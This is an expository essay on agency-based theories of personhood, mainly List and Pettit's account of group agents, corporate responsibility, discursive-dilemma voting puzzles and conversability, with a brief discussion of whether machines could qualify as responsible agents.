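# Agency-based accounts of personhood: being a person as something an agent does

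## Persons, agents and human beings

On agency-based accounts of personhood, being a person depends on what an agent can do, not on its species or what it is made of. Christian List and Philip Pettit give a much-discussed version in *Group Agency* (2011). They hold that a person is an agent that can take part in a system of mutual obligations, which means it can knowingly owe things to others and can make and answer claims. Adult human beings do this every day, and List and Pettit argue that some organised groups do too. Other philosophers have since asked whether a machine could.

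People often blame companies. Suppose an airline promises a customer a refund and then refuses to pay. The customer is angry with the airline, and probably not with the clerk who passed on the refusal or with shareholders who never heard of it. Something close to this happened in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and according to a chatbot on Air Canada's website, a traveller could buy a ticket first and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Moffatt bought two tickets on that basis, but the airline did not allow such late applications and refused the refund. The tribunal ordered it to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation (carelessly giving false information on which someone reasonably relies) rather than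 a broken promise, but in both cases the complaint is roughly that the airline should have stood by what it told its customer.

The tribunal held Air Canada responsible, although the airline has no body and, as far as anyone knows, no feelings. The decision identifies no employee as the culprit. The tribunal wrote that Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the website. The tribunal thus accepted one non-human candidate for responsibility and dismissed another. Whether this reflects a principled difference or only legal habit depends a good deal on what one means by "person".

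### Five things "person" can mean

The word "person" covers at least five notions: human being, agent, morally responsible agent, being with moral status, and legal person. A typical adult is all of these, so people don't have to distinguish between them in daily life. In less typical cases, something can be one of these without being another.

A newborn is a human being, and nearly everyone thinks it matters morally for its own sake, but nobody holds it responsible for what it does.

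An agent is a system that represents its surroundings, has goals, and acts on its representations to reach those goals. Even a simple robot can meet this standard. *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit 2023) describes one whose only goal is to keep the glasses, cups and bottles on a table upright. Its receptors scan the table top, and when they register a bottle on its side, the robot adjusts to the bottle's size, shape, distance and direction, then moves over, grips it and lifts. The robot can also fail. Odd lighting may mislead it about where an object is, or it may knock a cup off the edge. Pettit counts the robot as an agent but not the sunflower, which turns to follow the sun, because the sunflower copes with only one narrow sort of change. The robot is only an agent, though, and it would be silly to reproach it for breaking a cup.

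A morally responsible agent faces morally significant choices, can judge them in moral terms, and controls which option it takes. Dogs do not meet these conditions, though they are far more sophisticated agents than the robot. A dog that wants the sausage on the counter, for example, may wait until the cook has left the room. People scold dogs to train them, and do not expect them to explain themselves. List makes the same distinction in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, saying that humans can affect an animal's behaviour in many ways, but not by offering moral reasons, and that the animal cannot offer a justification in return.

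The dog does have moral status on most people's view, meaning that it matters morally for its own sake. Kicking it for fun wrongs the dog and not just its owner. List denies that companies have moral status, because he thinks it requires at least the potential for phenomenal consciousness, that is, for having subjective experiences. Some philosophers disagree and would extend a certain moral status to corporations.

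A legal person is an entity that the law treats as a holder of rights and duties, and it need not be an agent. New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* declares the Whanganui River and its tributaries, under the name Te Awa Tupua, to be a legal person with all the corresponding rights, powers, duties and liabilities. Because the river cannot exercise these itself, the Act sets up an office of two people to act and speak in its name, one nominated by the Māori tribes with interests in the river and one on behalf of the Crown.

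| | Human being | Agent | Morally responsible agent | Moral status | Legal person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | yes | barely, if at all | no | yes | yes |
| Dog | no | yes | no | yes, on most views | not in most legal systems |
| Table-tidying robot | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Company | no | yes, if suitably organised | disputed | disputed | yes |
| Whanganui River | no | no | no | disputed | yes |

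Many bad arguments about personhood confuse one category with another. Being a person in law does not show that a company deserves moral blame, since a river can be a person in law too. Nor does the fact that a machine is not human show that it could not be responsible for anything, unless there is a reason why only humans could be.

### Mousetraps and diamonds

The agency-based view also relies on the idea of a functional property, which comes from the philosophy of mind. A thing has a functional property because of what it does or can do, whatever its material. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* illustrates this with mousetraps, which may use a sprung metal bar, glue, a box or poison, and need only have in common that they can catch or kill mice. A diamond, by contrast, is a carbon crystal with a particular lattice structure, so a piece of cubic zirconia that was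 just as hard and clear would still not be a diamond.

Philosophers call a property multiply realised when things of relevantly different build have it. A sprung-bar trap and a glue trap, for example, both have the property of being a mousetrap. Functionalists think that mental states are like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), they hold that a state is a pain or a desire because of its role in the system it belongs to, meaning roughly its causes and effects. A creature with no neurons could then be in pain, provided that some state inside it played the right role.

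How often this happens in nature is less clear than philosophers once assumed. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, gives memory as a plausible case, since it depends on the hippocampus in humans and on quite different structures, called mushroom bodies, in bees. But Polger also reports doubts about a famous example, in which experimenters redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could see, but sceptics point out that they saw much worse than ordinary ferrets. The hearing area had also developed some of the anatomy of a normal visual area, so perhaps it was not such a different realiser.

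The ferret evidence weakens a theory of persons only to a limited extent. If being a person is a functional property, the definition still doesn't rule out any material. But the evidence does suggest some caution about assuming that silicon, or a board of directors, can really fill a role that human brains fill. Whether they can is a factual question that the definition alone can't settle.

### From companies to machines

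List is a philosopher at LMU Munich, and Pettit teaches at Princeton and the Australian National University. Their book is mainly about whether companies, churches and states are genuine agents, or just collections of individuals that give a misleading impression of unity. The answer affects how social scientists should explain what these bodies do, and whether anyone should hold the bodies themselves to account. List and Pettit concluded that group agents (organised collectives that meet the conditions of agency as a whole) do exist, over and above the people who compose them, and they wanted to reach that conclusion without positing a mysterious group mind.

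List argues in two steps that talk of what Microsoft wants is more than shorthand for what its managers or shareholders want. First, social scientists cannot make sense of how firms and states behave without ascribing goals and beliefs to them. Economists do this in the theory of the firm, and scholars of international relations did it when they modelled the Cold War as a game between two players. Second, if the best explanations of something require a property, that is a provisional reason to think the property real. The argument depends on the claim that explanations need these goals and beliefs, so someone who believes that a long enough story about individual managers would explain everything the firm does has no reason to accept the first step.

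A puzzle about voting, usually called the discursive dilemma, makes that view harder to hold. Townsend sets it out in *Groups with minds of their own making*. In the refund case, three managers might decide the airline's position by majority vote, one question at a time.

| | Did we mislead the customer? | If we did, do we owe a refund? | Do we owe a refund? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | No | No |
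| Manager B | No | Yes | No |
| Manager C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each manager's views are consistent, but the company's are not. It officially holds that it misled the customer, that it owes a refund if it did, and that it owes no refund, so nobody could do business with it on those terms. One remedy Townsend describes is the straw vote, in which the members provisionally record the majority view on each question, look for contradictions, and revise something before they ratify anything. Suppose the managers keep the first two answers and change the third. The company now holds that it owes a refund, although two of its three managers personally still think it doesn't. The company's views all came from its members, but its view on a question need not match what most of them think about that question.

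Not every group that acts together is an agent in this sense. Pettit contrasts a company with strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. The strangers act together effectively, but there is no fact about what the group would do if the child were on a crumbling cliff instead. A company has procedures for deciding what to do in a wide range of situations, including many it has never faced.

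The definition of an agent extends easily to machines, because it refers to representations, goals and action but not to people. The book introduced the idea of an agent with the example of a robot, as List later pointed out. In that later work, List describes three kinds of hardware for agency: biological in humans and other animals, electronic in robots and AI systems, and social in organised groups. On this view, a company is a sort of artificial intelligence that runs on people. Companies and autonomous machines also raise similar practical worries, since both can do serious harm in cases where the blame that individual humans deserve seems to add up to too little. List was not the first to see the parallel, and credits the philosopher Migle Laukyte in particular with having worked it out at length.

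List concedes that people make up a company, whereas they only design and run a machine. A company might therefore get its grasp of moral reasons from its members. A machine has no members, so List says it would need some other mechanism. That seems right, but it doesn't explain how engineers could build such a mechanism, which is the hard part.

The approach is still in use. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) proposes testing machines for free will by the conditions that apply to humans. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that a human being is an assembly of mindless cells. If having mindless parts doesn't rule out free will in humans, it can't by itself rule it out in computers. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) treats List's definition of an agent as the most systematic recent account of collective agency, and distinguishes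 moral from legal agency.

### Which notion the account is about

List and Pettit defend a performative conception of personhood, on which a person is whatever can perform the role of a person, regardless of what it is made of, much as a mousetrap is defined by what it does. They call the opposing view the intrinsicist conception. It holds that persons are distinguished by what they are in themselves, such as having a soul or a certain nature, more as a diamond is distinguished by what it is made of.

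"Performative" can mislead, because it suggests putting on a show. The standard example in philosophy of mind of a system that does only that is a giant look-up table, which pairs every possible question with a suitable answer prepared in advance. Many philosophers would deny that the table understood any of its replies, even though they were all right, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Filling a role can depend on a thing's inner workings as well as on its output. Townsend finds both in Pettit's account of persons, in which an inward ability to make up one's mind supports an outward ability to speak for oneself.

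Playing the role of a person takes several abilities together, a bundle of functions. Lawyers and philosophers also use "bundle" for the rights and duties that a community attaches to an entity when it treats it as a person. The Whanganui River has a bundle of rights and duties but none of the functions, which a parliament could not give it by passing an Act.

Of the five notions, the performative account is about the morally responsible agent, one that can owe and be owed and can answer for what it does. Moral status is a separate question. A newborn is not yet a person in this sense, but List takes it as obvious that babies have rights and matter in themselves, though they are not yet moral agents. A company, by contrast, may be fully answerable for a refund and still have only derivative rights, which it holds because they serve the interests of others.

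## When an agent can be held responsible

The table-tidying robot and the airline are both agents on List and Pettit's account, but only the airline can sensibly be blamed. List and Pettit explain the difference by starting from a minimal idea of agency and adding further abilities to it.

### What the robot has

List and Pettit define an agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that motivate it, and "a capacity to process them and to act on that basis" (*Group Agency*, p. 20, quoted in Laukyte 2017, *Artificial agents among us*). The robot has all three. List and Pettit call both kinds of state attitudes, but the word does not imply that the robot feels anything.

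An agent can do all this well or badly, so the book also gives three standards of rationality (page 24). An agent's attitudes should fit the facts, one another, and the agent's actions. The robot fails the first standard if it registers a standing bottle as fallen. It fails the second if it registers a bottle as both standing and fallen. It fails the third if it correctly registers a fallen bottle and has the goal of setting it upright, but then shoves it onto the floor.

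Any agent fails occasionally, but a system that always failed would hardly be an agent. Laukyte imagines a thermostat with a target of 25°C that responds to a room at 15°C by setting the temperature to 10°C. Unless the device is broken, Laukyte would not count it as a rational agent, and it is hard to see how 25°C is its target at all.

List (2019) accepts in *Group Responsibility* that even a properly working thermostat can be interpreted as meeting the conditions of agency. Pettit, who excludes the sunflower, would presumably exclude the thermostat too, so he and List may disagree about where agency begins. This matters little for blame, because nobody holds thermostats responsible.

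### Evidence of agency

The philosopher Daniel Dennett has an influential answer to the question of how to tell whether something, such as a company, has attitudes. He describes taking the "intentional stance" towards a thing, which means explaining and predicting its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. This works very well for people and quite well for firms, but poorly for volcanoes, which physics predicts better. Dennett counts anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" as an intentional system by definition.

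List compares this with Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, which a computer passes if an observer cannot tell its answers from a person's. In both cases, a thing qualifies because of how well an observer can make sense of it. List thinks this confuses good evidence of agency with agency itself, which consists in actually having the representations, the goals and the capacity to act on them.

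Suppose a puppeteer makes a puppet chase a ball. A child who cannot see the strings predicts the puppet's movements quite well by supposing it wants the ball. On List's view, the child is wrong despite having good evidence, because nothing in the puppet represents the ball. A defender of Dennett could reply that the child would predict even better if she saw the strings and treated the puppeteer as the agent. This reply is fair, and it suggests that the two views will usually agree when all the evidence is available.

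Laukyte and List still differ about what it means to blame a company. Laukyte agrees with Dennett here, and treats talk of an artificial agent's beliefs as a useful device that leaves open what goes on inside the agent. This seems fine for prediction but less suitable for blame, because it would be odd to punish a firm for an intention that was only a useful way to predict its behaviour. List's version avoids this problem but requires more evidence, since one has to find something in the firm's organisation that actually functions as a belief or a goal.

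### From agency to responsibility

On page 154 of the book, which Laukyte also quotes, List and Pettit start from the everyday thought that an agent is a candidate for blame if it did something bad and for praise if it did something good. It is only a candidate because it may not be the right sort of agent. On page 158, they set three conditions for being fit to be held responsible.

To be held responsible, an agent must first face a morally significant choice, one that involves "the possibility of doing something good or bad, right or wrong". Picking one of two identical cups doesn't count. The agent must also be able to judge the options in moral terms. Laukyte gives the example of several people claiming the same scarce resource. The agent has to understand that withholding it may harm someone and that some people may have a better claim than others, perhaps because they need it more.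 Finally, the agent must control which option it takes. Someone who breaks a vase because their arm jerks in a spasm has not done anything wrong.

In later work, List takes the morally significant choice for granted and adds the condition that the agent must have, or at least have reasonable access to, the information it needs to assess its options. People whom others have brainwashed or kept in ignorance are therefore not fully responsible for what they do. Because reasonable access is enough, a paint manufacturer that never tested its paint for lead could not excuse itself by saying that it didn't know.

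List assumes that these conditions are sufficient as well as necessary, and many critics would object to this. The conditions do not include guilt, remorse or the capacity to suffer from punishment. Anyone who thinks blame makes sense only when its target can feel it would consider them incomplete, and List does not try to refute that view here.

If these conditions are right, though, a group can plausibly meet them. Companies regularly face morally significant choices, such as whether to pay for a repair. They are also at least as well placed as any individual to find out how their choices will affect other people. List sees no reason why an organisation could not have procedures for judging what is permissible and acting on those judgements. Many already have ethics committees and compliance departments. Outsiders can then challenge the organisation with reasons and expect an answer, which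 makes it conversable in Pettit's sense.

One could object that the moral thinking really happens in the members. List answers that what matters is whether the organisation as a whole responds to reasons, however it does so. This seems right. If every engineer in a firm privately thinks a product is dangerous, but no procedure carries that opinion to the people who decide, the firm can't make that judgement, however conscientious its members are. But it also means that a firm's capacity for moral judgement depends on how well its procedures combine its members' views, and combining them well is surprisingly hard.

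### Three directors and a well

The refund case in the previous section showed three consistent managers producing an inconsistent company. Here is a variant with a slightly stricter logic. A small water company has three directors, who vote on three propositions:

- P: the village well is contaminated.
- P if and only if Q: the company should close the well if it is contaminated, and only then.
- Q: the company should close the well.

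| | P | P if and only if Q | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Director A thinks the well is contaminated, accepts the rule that the company should close the well if and only if it is contaminated, and wants to close it. Director B agrees that the well is contaminated but rejects the rule, because the villagers' only other water comes from a river that is even worse. Director C accepts the rule but believes the well is clean. All three are reasonable. The company, however, holds that the well is contaminated, accepts the rule, and holds that it should not close the well. This breaks the second standard of rationality, that attitudes should fit one another.

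If the directors treat this as a straw vote, as the managers did in the refund case, they can still make their answers consistent by changing one. With "if and only if", three answers are consistent exactly when an odd number of them are yes. The provisional answers contain two yeses, so changing any one of the three would work.

| Answer the directors change | Company's position | Director who already holds it |
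|---|---|---|
| Q becomes yes | The well is contaminated, the rule holds, close the well | A |
| P becomes no | The well is clean, the rule holds, leave it open | C |
| The rule becomes no | The well is contaminated, the rule fails, leave it open | B |

Logic doesn't determine which change the directors should make. Suppose they order a second test, which confirms the contamination, and arrange for tankers to bring in clean water, which solves the river problem. They might then keep the first two answers and change the third, so the company ratifies the decision to close the well. Director B may still dislike the rule, and Director C may still distrust the test, but the company has a position it can explain to the villagers.

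It would be nice to have an automatic voting rule that made the discussion unnecessary. List and Pettit showed that there is a limit to what any such rule can do. Pauer-Studer, in *A Constitutive Account of Group Agency*, sets out the four requirements in their theorem:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of consistent and complete individual views.
- Collective rationality: the group's resulting views are consistent and complete.
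- Anonymity: every member's views have equal weight.
- Systematicity: the group's view on each proposition depends only on what members think about that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

No rule can meet all four when the propositions are logically connected in the relevant way. Simple majority voting meets three of them but fails on collective rationality, as in the case of the well. List and Pettit think the best solution is to relax systematicity, so that the group's answer to one question can depend on its answers to others. The directors did this when they let their answers about the contamination and the rule settle the question of closure.

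The company can also do the same thing more mechanically. Under a premise-based procedure, it votes on P and on the rule, derives Q from the results, and closes the well. Under a conclusion-based procedure, it votes only on Q and leaves the well open. Because it takes no view of the reasons, it cannot explain the decision to a villager who asks. This is a serious drawback for an organisation that has to answer for its decisions. A group can also decide the most basic questions first and derive the rest, or let the members who know most about each premise decide it, so that chemists vote on the water and lawyers on the company's duties.

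Someone who doubts that groups are really agents can point to tactical voting. If Director B knows that the company will use the premise-based procedure, B can get the well left open by pretending to think that it is clean. P then loses by two votes to one, and the company concludes that it should not close the well. From the record, the company appears to have reasoned from premises, but it reached its conclusion because one director voted tactically. Cases like this weaken List's claim that social scientists need to ascribe beliefs and goals to the group. They don't refute it, since plenty of votes are sincere. How often members vote tactically is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't address.

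### How a company controls what its employees do

Even a company whose judgements are faultless can act only through people. A particular employee refuses the refund or shuts off the well, and that employee could usually have done something else. So the control seems to belong to the employee.

List holds that an agent controls what it does only if it has alternatives open to it and its own intentions make the difference to what happens. A company often has alternatives. Its board may have discussed a safer course of action and rejected it. We can test whether the company's intentions make the difference by imagining that they were different. Suppose an airline has decided to refuse all late claims, and a clerk sends a refusal. If that clerk had been off sick, a colleague would have sent the same letter, but if the airline had decided to pay late claims, the clerk would have paid. The refusal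 therefore depends on the airline's decision and hardly at all on which clerk handled the claim.

If the clerk instead ignored the airline's policy and refused the claim out of spite, the refusal would be more like a spasm than an action for the airline. The airline might still deserve blame for a different failing, poor supervision.

A harder problem is that the clerk's own decision seems to be enough to produce the letter, so it is unclear how the airline's decision could also be a cause. List points out that the same puzzle arises for individuals, since the processes in a person's brain also seem to be enough to move the person's arm. He thinks the answers philosophers have given for individuals carry over to companies, though he doesn't work this out in detail. But his comparison means that anyone who uses the puzzle to deny that companies have control has to explain why it doesn't also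 show that people lack control.

The critic might say that clerks, unlike brain cells, can refuse. In a relevant thought experiment, List imagines a small agent doing the work of a person's cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. If the person crossed the room, the action would still be the person's. This is fairly convincing about whose action it is, but it doesn't excuse the clerk, because a small agent that could see what its movements were for might deserve some blame too.

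List agrees that members can be responsible alongside the group if they knowingly and voluntarily carry out its decisions, authorise them (as directors or owners do), or design the organisation. But he denies that the members' responsibility will always add up to the group's.

Asking whether a result would have happened without an agent may not show whether the agent contributed to it. Suppose a board of nine approves a harmful plan by seven votes to two. The plan would still have passed if any one of the seven had voted against it. List mentions a subtler test, which asks whether a vote was a necessary part of some set of votes that was enough for the result. Five votes are enough on a board of nine, so in any set of five supporting votes, each vote is necessary. By this test, all seven supporters contributed.

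Sometimes nobody can be blamed for voting for a group's decision, because nobody did. List describes a court of three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if he did the act, the contract prohibited it, and the contract was valid. Each judge answers no to a different one of these questions and yes to the other two, so all three think the defendant is not liable. Yet a majority answers yes to each question, so a court that used the premise-based procedure would find him liable. That verdict could do serious harm even though no judge supported it and each answered every question honestly and carefully.

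### The ferry and the hurricane

Pettit's standard example of this problem is the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in 1987 on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the operating company had terrible safety standards. A legal commentator whom List quotes described the company as infected from top to bottom with "the disease of sloppiness". Yet the courts found no one responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. According to the same commentator, the courts could not give any weight to the company's sloppiness because the law required them to find an individual who was liable.

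Philosophers call such a shortfall a responsibility gap. List borrows the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition, by which there is a gap when a merely minimal agent does something, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a normal human being who had done the same thing would have been responsible. A merely minimal agent can act but is not fit to be held responsible. Whether the gap in the ferry case was real depends on whether the company could judge its choices and control them. If it could, it was more than a minimal agent, and people could have closed the gap by blaming the company itself.

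List likes the conclusion that the company was responsible, but he rejects the argument that it must have been because otherwise nobody would have been responsible enough. Terrible things can happen without anyone being responsible enough for them. A hurricane can do enormous damage for which people bear little responsibility, and it doesn't follow that the hurricane is to blame. List makes the same point with a stampede in a town centre, caused by an unforeseeable coincidence in the movements of pedestrians. People get hurt, but neither the police nor the council nor anyone in the crowd did anything wrong, and the crowd as a whole is far too disorganised to be held responsible.

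The gap does give us a reason to look again. Hein Duijf, whose comments List reports, suggests that someone who finds responsibility gaps unacceptable can deny that the case involves a gap, set a stricter standard for individuals, or accept that groups can be responsible. In the ferry case, a stricter standard for managers looks like a serious alternative to blaming the company. A manager who tolerates sloppy procedures for years has arguably done something wrong, even if no single omission seems very bad. This option is unavailable only when the individuals have behaved reasonably, as the three judges did.

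So whether a group was responsible depends on what it was able to do, and one has to examine its organisation to find out. List therefore proposes that regulators allow powerful organisations to operate in high-stakes settings only if they have procedures that make them fit to be held responsible, and perhaps enough money or insurance to pay compensation. Under this rule, if the ferry company was too badly organised to be responsible for anything, regulators should never have let it run a ferry. List would apply a similar rule to autonomous machines. The proposal seems a sensible way to stop companies from escaping blame through their own incompetence, though regulators would need a way to check whether an ethics committee actually influences decisions.

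### Does the moral part fit the mechanical part?

The robot does not consider whether it has a good reason to set the bottles upright, but a company must consider such questions about its own goals to be fit to be held responsible. Pauer-Studer argues that List and Pettit never explain how these two kinds of agency are connected. They begin with a mechanical account of how beliefs and desires produce behaviour, and later in the book they add critical reflection and the ability to respond to reasons. In Pauer-Studer's view, these are normative abilities that a purely functional description cannot capture.

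Pauer-Studer gives the example of a hungry man who believes that the café round the corner has food. The mechanical account explains why he walks there. But he can also ask whether he should go, since cooking at home might be better. If he decides to go, his reasoning should be what makes him walk there. Pauer-Studer thinks that an account of agency has to show how the agent connects reasoning to action, and that List and Pettit describe the reasoning and the action but not this connection.

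The objection is stronger for groups. The robot's program makes it the agent it is, so a robot without a program would not be an agent. A group, however, can choose between a premise-based procedure, a conclusion-based one and a long discussion. To choose well, it has to consider what kind of organisation it is and what it is for. Pauer-Studer concludes that a group must be an agent before it can assess its procedures, so the procedures cannot be what makes it one.

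She proposes instead that standards of making sense are part of what agency is. For a group, these standards come largely from its constitution, meaning its legal form, structure and declared aims. A company that promises to respect workers' rights and then moves production to a country where it can exploit workers acts in a way that makes no sense given that commitment. Its members then have grounds to criticise it by its own standards.

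List and Pettit could accept part of this without giving up much. They never claimed that the robot's abilities were enough for responsibility, and their conditions on page 158 require more. They want a definition of agency that covers dogs and robots, which can act without asking what they ought to do. Pauer-Studer does not think that the robot is an agent in the full sense, or that it literally has beliefs, so some of the disagreement is about how to use the word "agent".

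They could also connect the company's moral judgements to its actions. The water company's rule about when it should close a well is a moral judgement, and the company's procedures handle it along with its other attitudes. When the directors notice that the rule conflicts with their other answers, they revise the rule or one of those answers, and the result determines whether an engineer shuts off the well. The moral judgement thus helps to cause the action in the same way as the belief about contamination does. The company also does not have to exist before it has any procedures. Its founders can supply the first ones, and the company can later use those to assess and replace them, much as children grow up with habits that they did not choose and may come to reject.

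The functional account has difficulty settling whether a machine that stores a rule, checks it for consistency and acts on it takes the rule to be right or merely runs it. List and Pettit can say that an agent treats a rule as right if it defends the rule when challenged, notices when it has broken it, and gives it up when it meets a better reason. Pauer-Studer would want the agent to endorse the rule as well. But her account has a related problem, because it implies that the exploitative company would make perfect sense if it had committed itself to ruthless profit from the start. She expects public pressure to push firms towards shared ethical standards, and it often does, but a firm can act entirely in line with its constitution and still behave very badly.

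## What a person can do that other agents cannot

List and Pettit say in *Group Agency* that a person can "perform effectively in the space of obligations", their name for the practice of mutual obligation (p. 173). An agent that defends its rules when someone challenges them already does part of what they describe.

Suppose Ben borrows Ana's van and promises to bring it back by noon on Saturday, when she needs it for work. To take part in this agreement, Ben must know that he owes her the van and that she knows it too. He must also be able to make claims of his own. If Ana assured him that the brakes were fine and they weren't, he can complain to her and expect an answer. When she rings at one o'clock to ask where the van is, he must be able to treat the fact that he owes it to her as a reason to bring it back. A dog may drop a shoe when its owner shouts without understanding that it owes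 the shoe to anyone.

The word "effectively" leaves room for failure. Ben can bring the van back late and still be a person, since people often break promises. A swindler who borrows vans and sells them is a harder case. If the swindler could act on the owners' claims but doesn't, the swindler is a person behaving badly. If the swindler could never act on anyone's claims, the definition seems to exclude the swindler, although most people would still blame anyone who sold borrowed vans.

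Ben was committed to not selling the van, though he never promised to keep it. Pettit calls such unspoken commitments virtual commitments. Where everyone openly expects everyone else to tell the truth and respect property, a person who doesn't object counts as having accepted those norms. In *Lecture 6. Minds that speak assume responsibility for what they do*, Pettit adds that silence commits people only if it is voluntary. If a tenant would lose her home by objecting to her landlord's rules, her silence doesn't count as agreement. Pettit's argument requires only that many people belong to some group, perhaps of friends, in which they could object.

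### Report, avowal and pledge

People need others to rely on what they say about their own plans, but words give others little reason to do so when the speaker has little to lose by being wrong. Pettit's *Lecture 4. Minds that speak form commitments and community* explains how speakers can put more at stake. Suppose Omar is moving house on Saturday and asks whether Lena will help. She can report her state of mind much as she would describe someone else's, by saying that she seems inclined to come but may be wrong about that. She can avow an intention, by saying she means to come. Or she can pledge it, by promising to come. Which of these she chose matters if she doesn't turn up.

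| What Lena did | "I misread my own mind" | "I changed my mind" | "I broke my leg" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported an inclination | open | open | open |
| Avowed an intention | given up | open | open |
| Pledged an intention | given up | given up | open |

Lena makes her word more believable by giving up excuses. Omar can see that a promise exposes her to more blame than a report would, so he has more reason to believe it and cancel the removal firm. Avowal is so common that people have to make a special effort to show that they are only reporting.

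Lena can promise to come on Saturday, but she cannot promise to go on believing that Omar's new flat is a bargain, because she may learn about the damp. Nor can she promise to keep a preference, since her preferences depend on what the options turn out to be like. She can commit to an intention because the promise itself gives her a new reason to keep it. If she would rather stay in bed on Saturday, her reputation for reliability still gives her a reason to come.

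When Saturday comes, then, Lena can't excuse herself by saying that she never really wanted to help or that she no longer wants to. A broken leg would excuse her, but if she doesn't help and has no excuse of that kind, Omar may fairly reproach her.

Pettit's *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* gives the example of a company whose officers sign a contract to repay a debt on a fixed schedule at a fixed rate of interest. Disgruntled shareholders cannot later claim that the officers mistook the company's intention, because the officers created that intention by signing under the company's rules, rather than describing one that already existed. A new board that dislikes the loan can't plead a change of mind either, because the company promised to pay. If the bank's payment system fails on the due date, however, the company has an excuse much like Lena's broken leg.

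Lena could have chosen only to report, but Pettit thinks that a group speaking through its authorised spokesperson always at least avows. What the spokesperson says settles what the group thinks, so the spokesperson cannot have misread the group's mind. A press officer who polled the staff and announced the results would be reporting what the staff think, not what the company thinks. If a company fails to live up to what its spokesperson said, the spokesperson can resign, apologise on its behalf or offer an excuse other than having misread its mind.

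Groups have an excuse that individuals lack. A company can say that the person who spoke had no authority to speak for it. Air Canada made a similar argument about its chatbot and lost. Outsiders therefore have some say in whose words count as the company's, whatever its internal rules are.

### Making up one's mind

A promise from Lena would be a bluff if she had no influence over whether her intention lasted. Pettit calls the ability she needs "making up one's mind", and Townsend divides it into reasoning, inquiry and self-control.

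Reasoning, in Pettit's sense, means examining one's own attitudes. The table-tidying robot may have consistent representations, but only because its engineers built it well, and it can't check whether two of them conflict. Language helps people do this, because a sentence puts a thought into a form they can inspect. Inquiry means looking for evidence. Townsend's example is a newcomer to Austria who wants to understand its politics. Reading the papers and talking to colleagues is wiser than believing everything one outspoken neighbour says. Self-control is for cases where reasoning and inquiry have not worked. Someone who has concluded that eating meat is wrong, but finds the conviction slipping, might shop only in meat-free stores and avoid dinners with friends who eat meat.

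A company can do all of this too. It can take a straw vote to check whether its views are consistent, commission a study, and set up an audit department to make sure it follows its own policies.

Making up one's mind also gives a person what Pettit calls maker's knowledge. If someone asks whether you think the train will be late, you check the departure board rather than examine your own mind. Once you have settled the question, you know what you believe. This is why it is usually safe for people to give up the excuse of having misread their own minds.

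### From conversation to blame

Agents that can speak for themselves in this way are conversable. Others can address them with reasons, and they can answer for what they think and do, and change it in response. Pettit argues that conversable agents, including corporations, are fit to be held responsible.

Pettit defends the step from conversability to responsibility by asking what people do when they hold someone responsible. They aren't just identifying a cause, as they might with a hurricane, or training the culprit, as they might with a dog. Such training tends to fail with people once they notice it. Pettit mentions a cartoon in which a boss spoils the method by telling an employee, "They tell me, Jones, that you respond well to intimidation." Omar, by contrast, can openly remind Lena of her promise, because he expects the promise itself to move her. *The Conversive Theory of Respect*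 (Pettit, 2021) bases respect on the same idea, so that respecting people involves a firm commitment to treating them as partners in conversation.

If Lena breaks her promise to Omar without an excuse, he will probably assume that she understands what a promise is and rebuke her, though he might instead wonder whether she does understand. Pettit thinks that anyone who is open to such a rebuke can judge what others may expect and act on that judgement. In a choice that matters, such an agent meets List and Pettit's three conditions for responsibility.

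A company might protest that it cannot make moral judgements. Pettit replies that this is self-contradictory, because a company needs the concepts of right and wrong to make the claim. His reply seems too quick, because a colour-blind man can understand the words "red" and "green" well enough to say truthfully that he can't tell the colours apart. A company might likewise understand the word "wrong" and still be very bad at recognising wrongs. Pettit has a better reply to the excuse that a company has no means of controlling its staff. Most companies could set up the necessary monitoring, so the excuse might cover one or two failures but not a long series of them.

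Blame also raises a worry about free will. If Lena was able to keep her promise and didn't, perhaps something misfired in her brain, and it seems harsh to blame her for that. Pettit answers that blame is meant to get people to live up to shared expectations, and it would no longer serve that purpose if every failure with a natural explanation were excused. In his sixth lecture, he goes further and says that to have free will, in the relevant sense, is just to be open to exhortation.

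Someone who thinks blame must be deserved will say Pettit has only shown that it is useful. Pettit's answer also makes blame more like dog training, since he thinks of it as a demand with a penalty attached. Blame differs from training only if the agent can respond to the reason behind the demand as well as to the penalty. This is hard to check with companies, because a firm that cares about its customers and a firm that fears bad publicity may behave the same way.

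Pettit stresses that this makes companies persons only in a functional sense, with no moral status. He finds a precedent in 1246, when Pope Innocent IV described corporate bodies, such as the University of Paris, as *personae fictae*. Theologians took this to mean pretend persons, while lawyers took it to mean artificial persons, made by human beings but real enough. Innocent inferred that nobody could excommunicate a university, since it had no soul to send to hell, but the lawyers added that a court could still punish it.

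### How a group gets a voice

Pettit's five elements of group agency explain how people can build a speaker of this kind. The group needs purposive flexibility, which means it can cope with varied circumstances, as the strangers on the beach could not. It also needs the acquiescence of its members. Ants and bees form colonies that act much like single agents, but more or less automatically. Human members have to go along knowingly, though not necessarily voluntarily. A worker who takes a factory job because the alternative is starvation still takes part in what the firm does.

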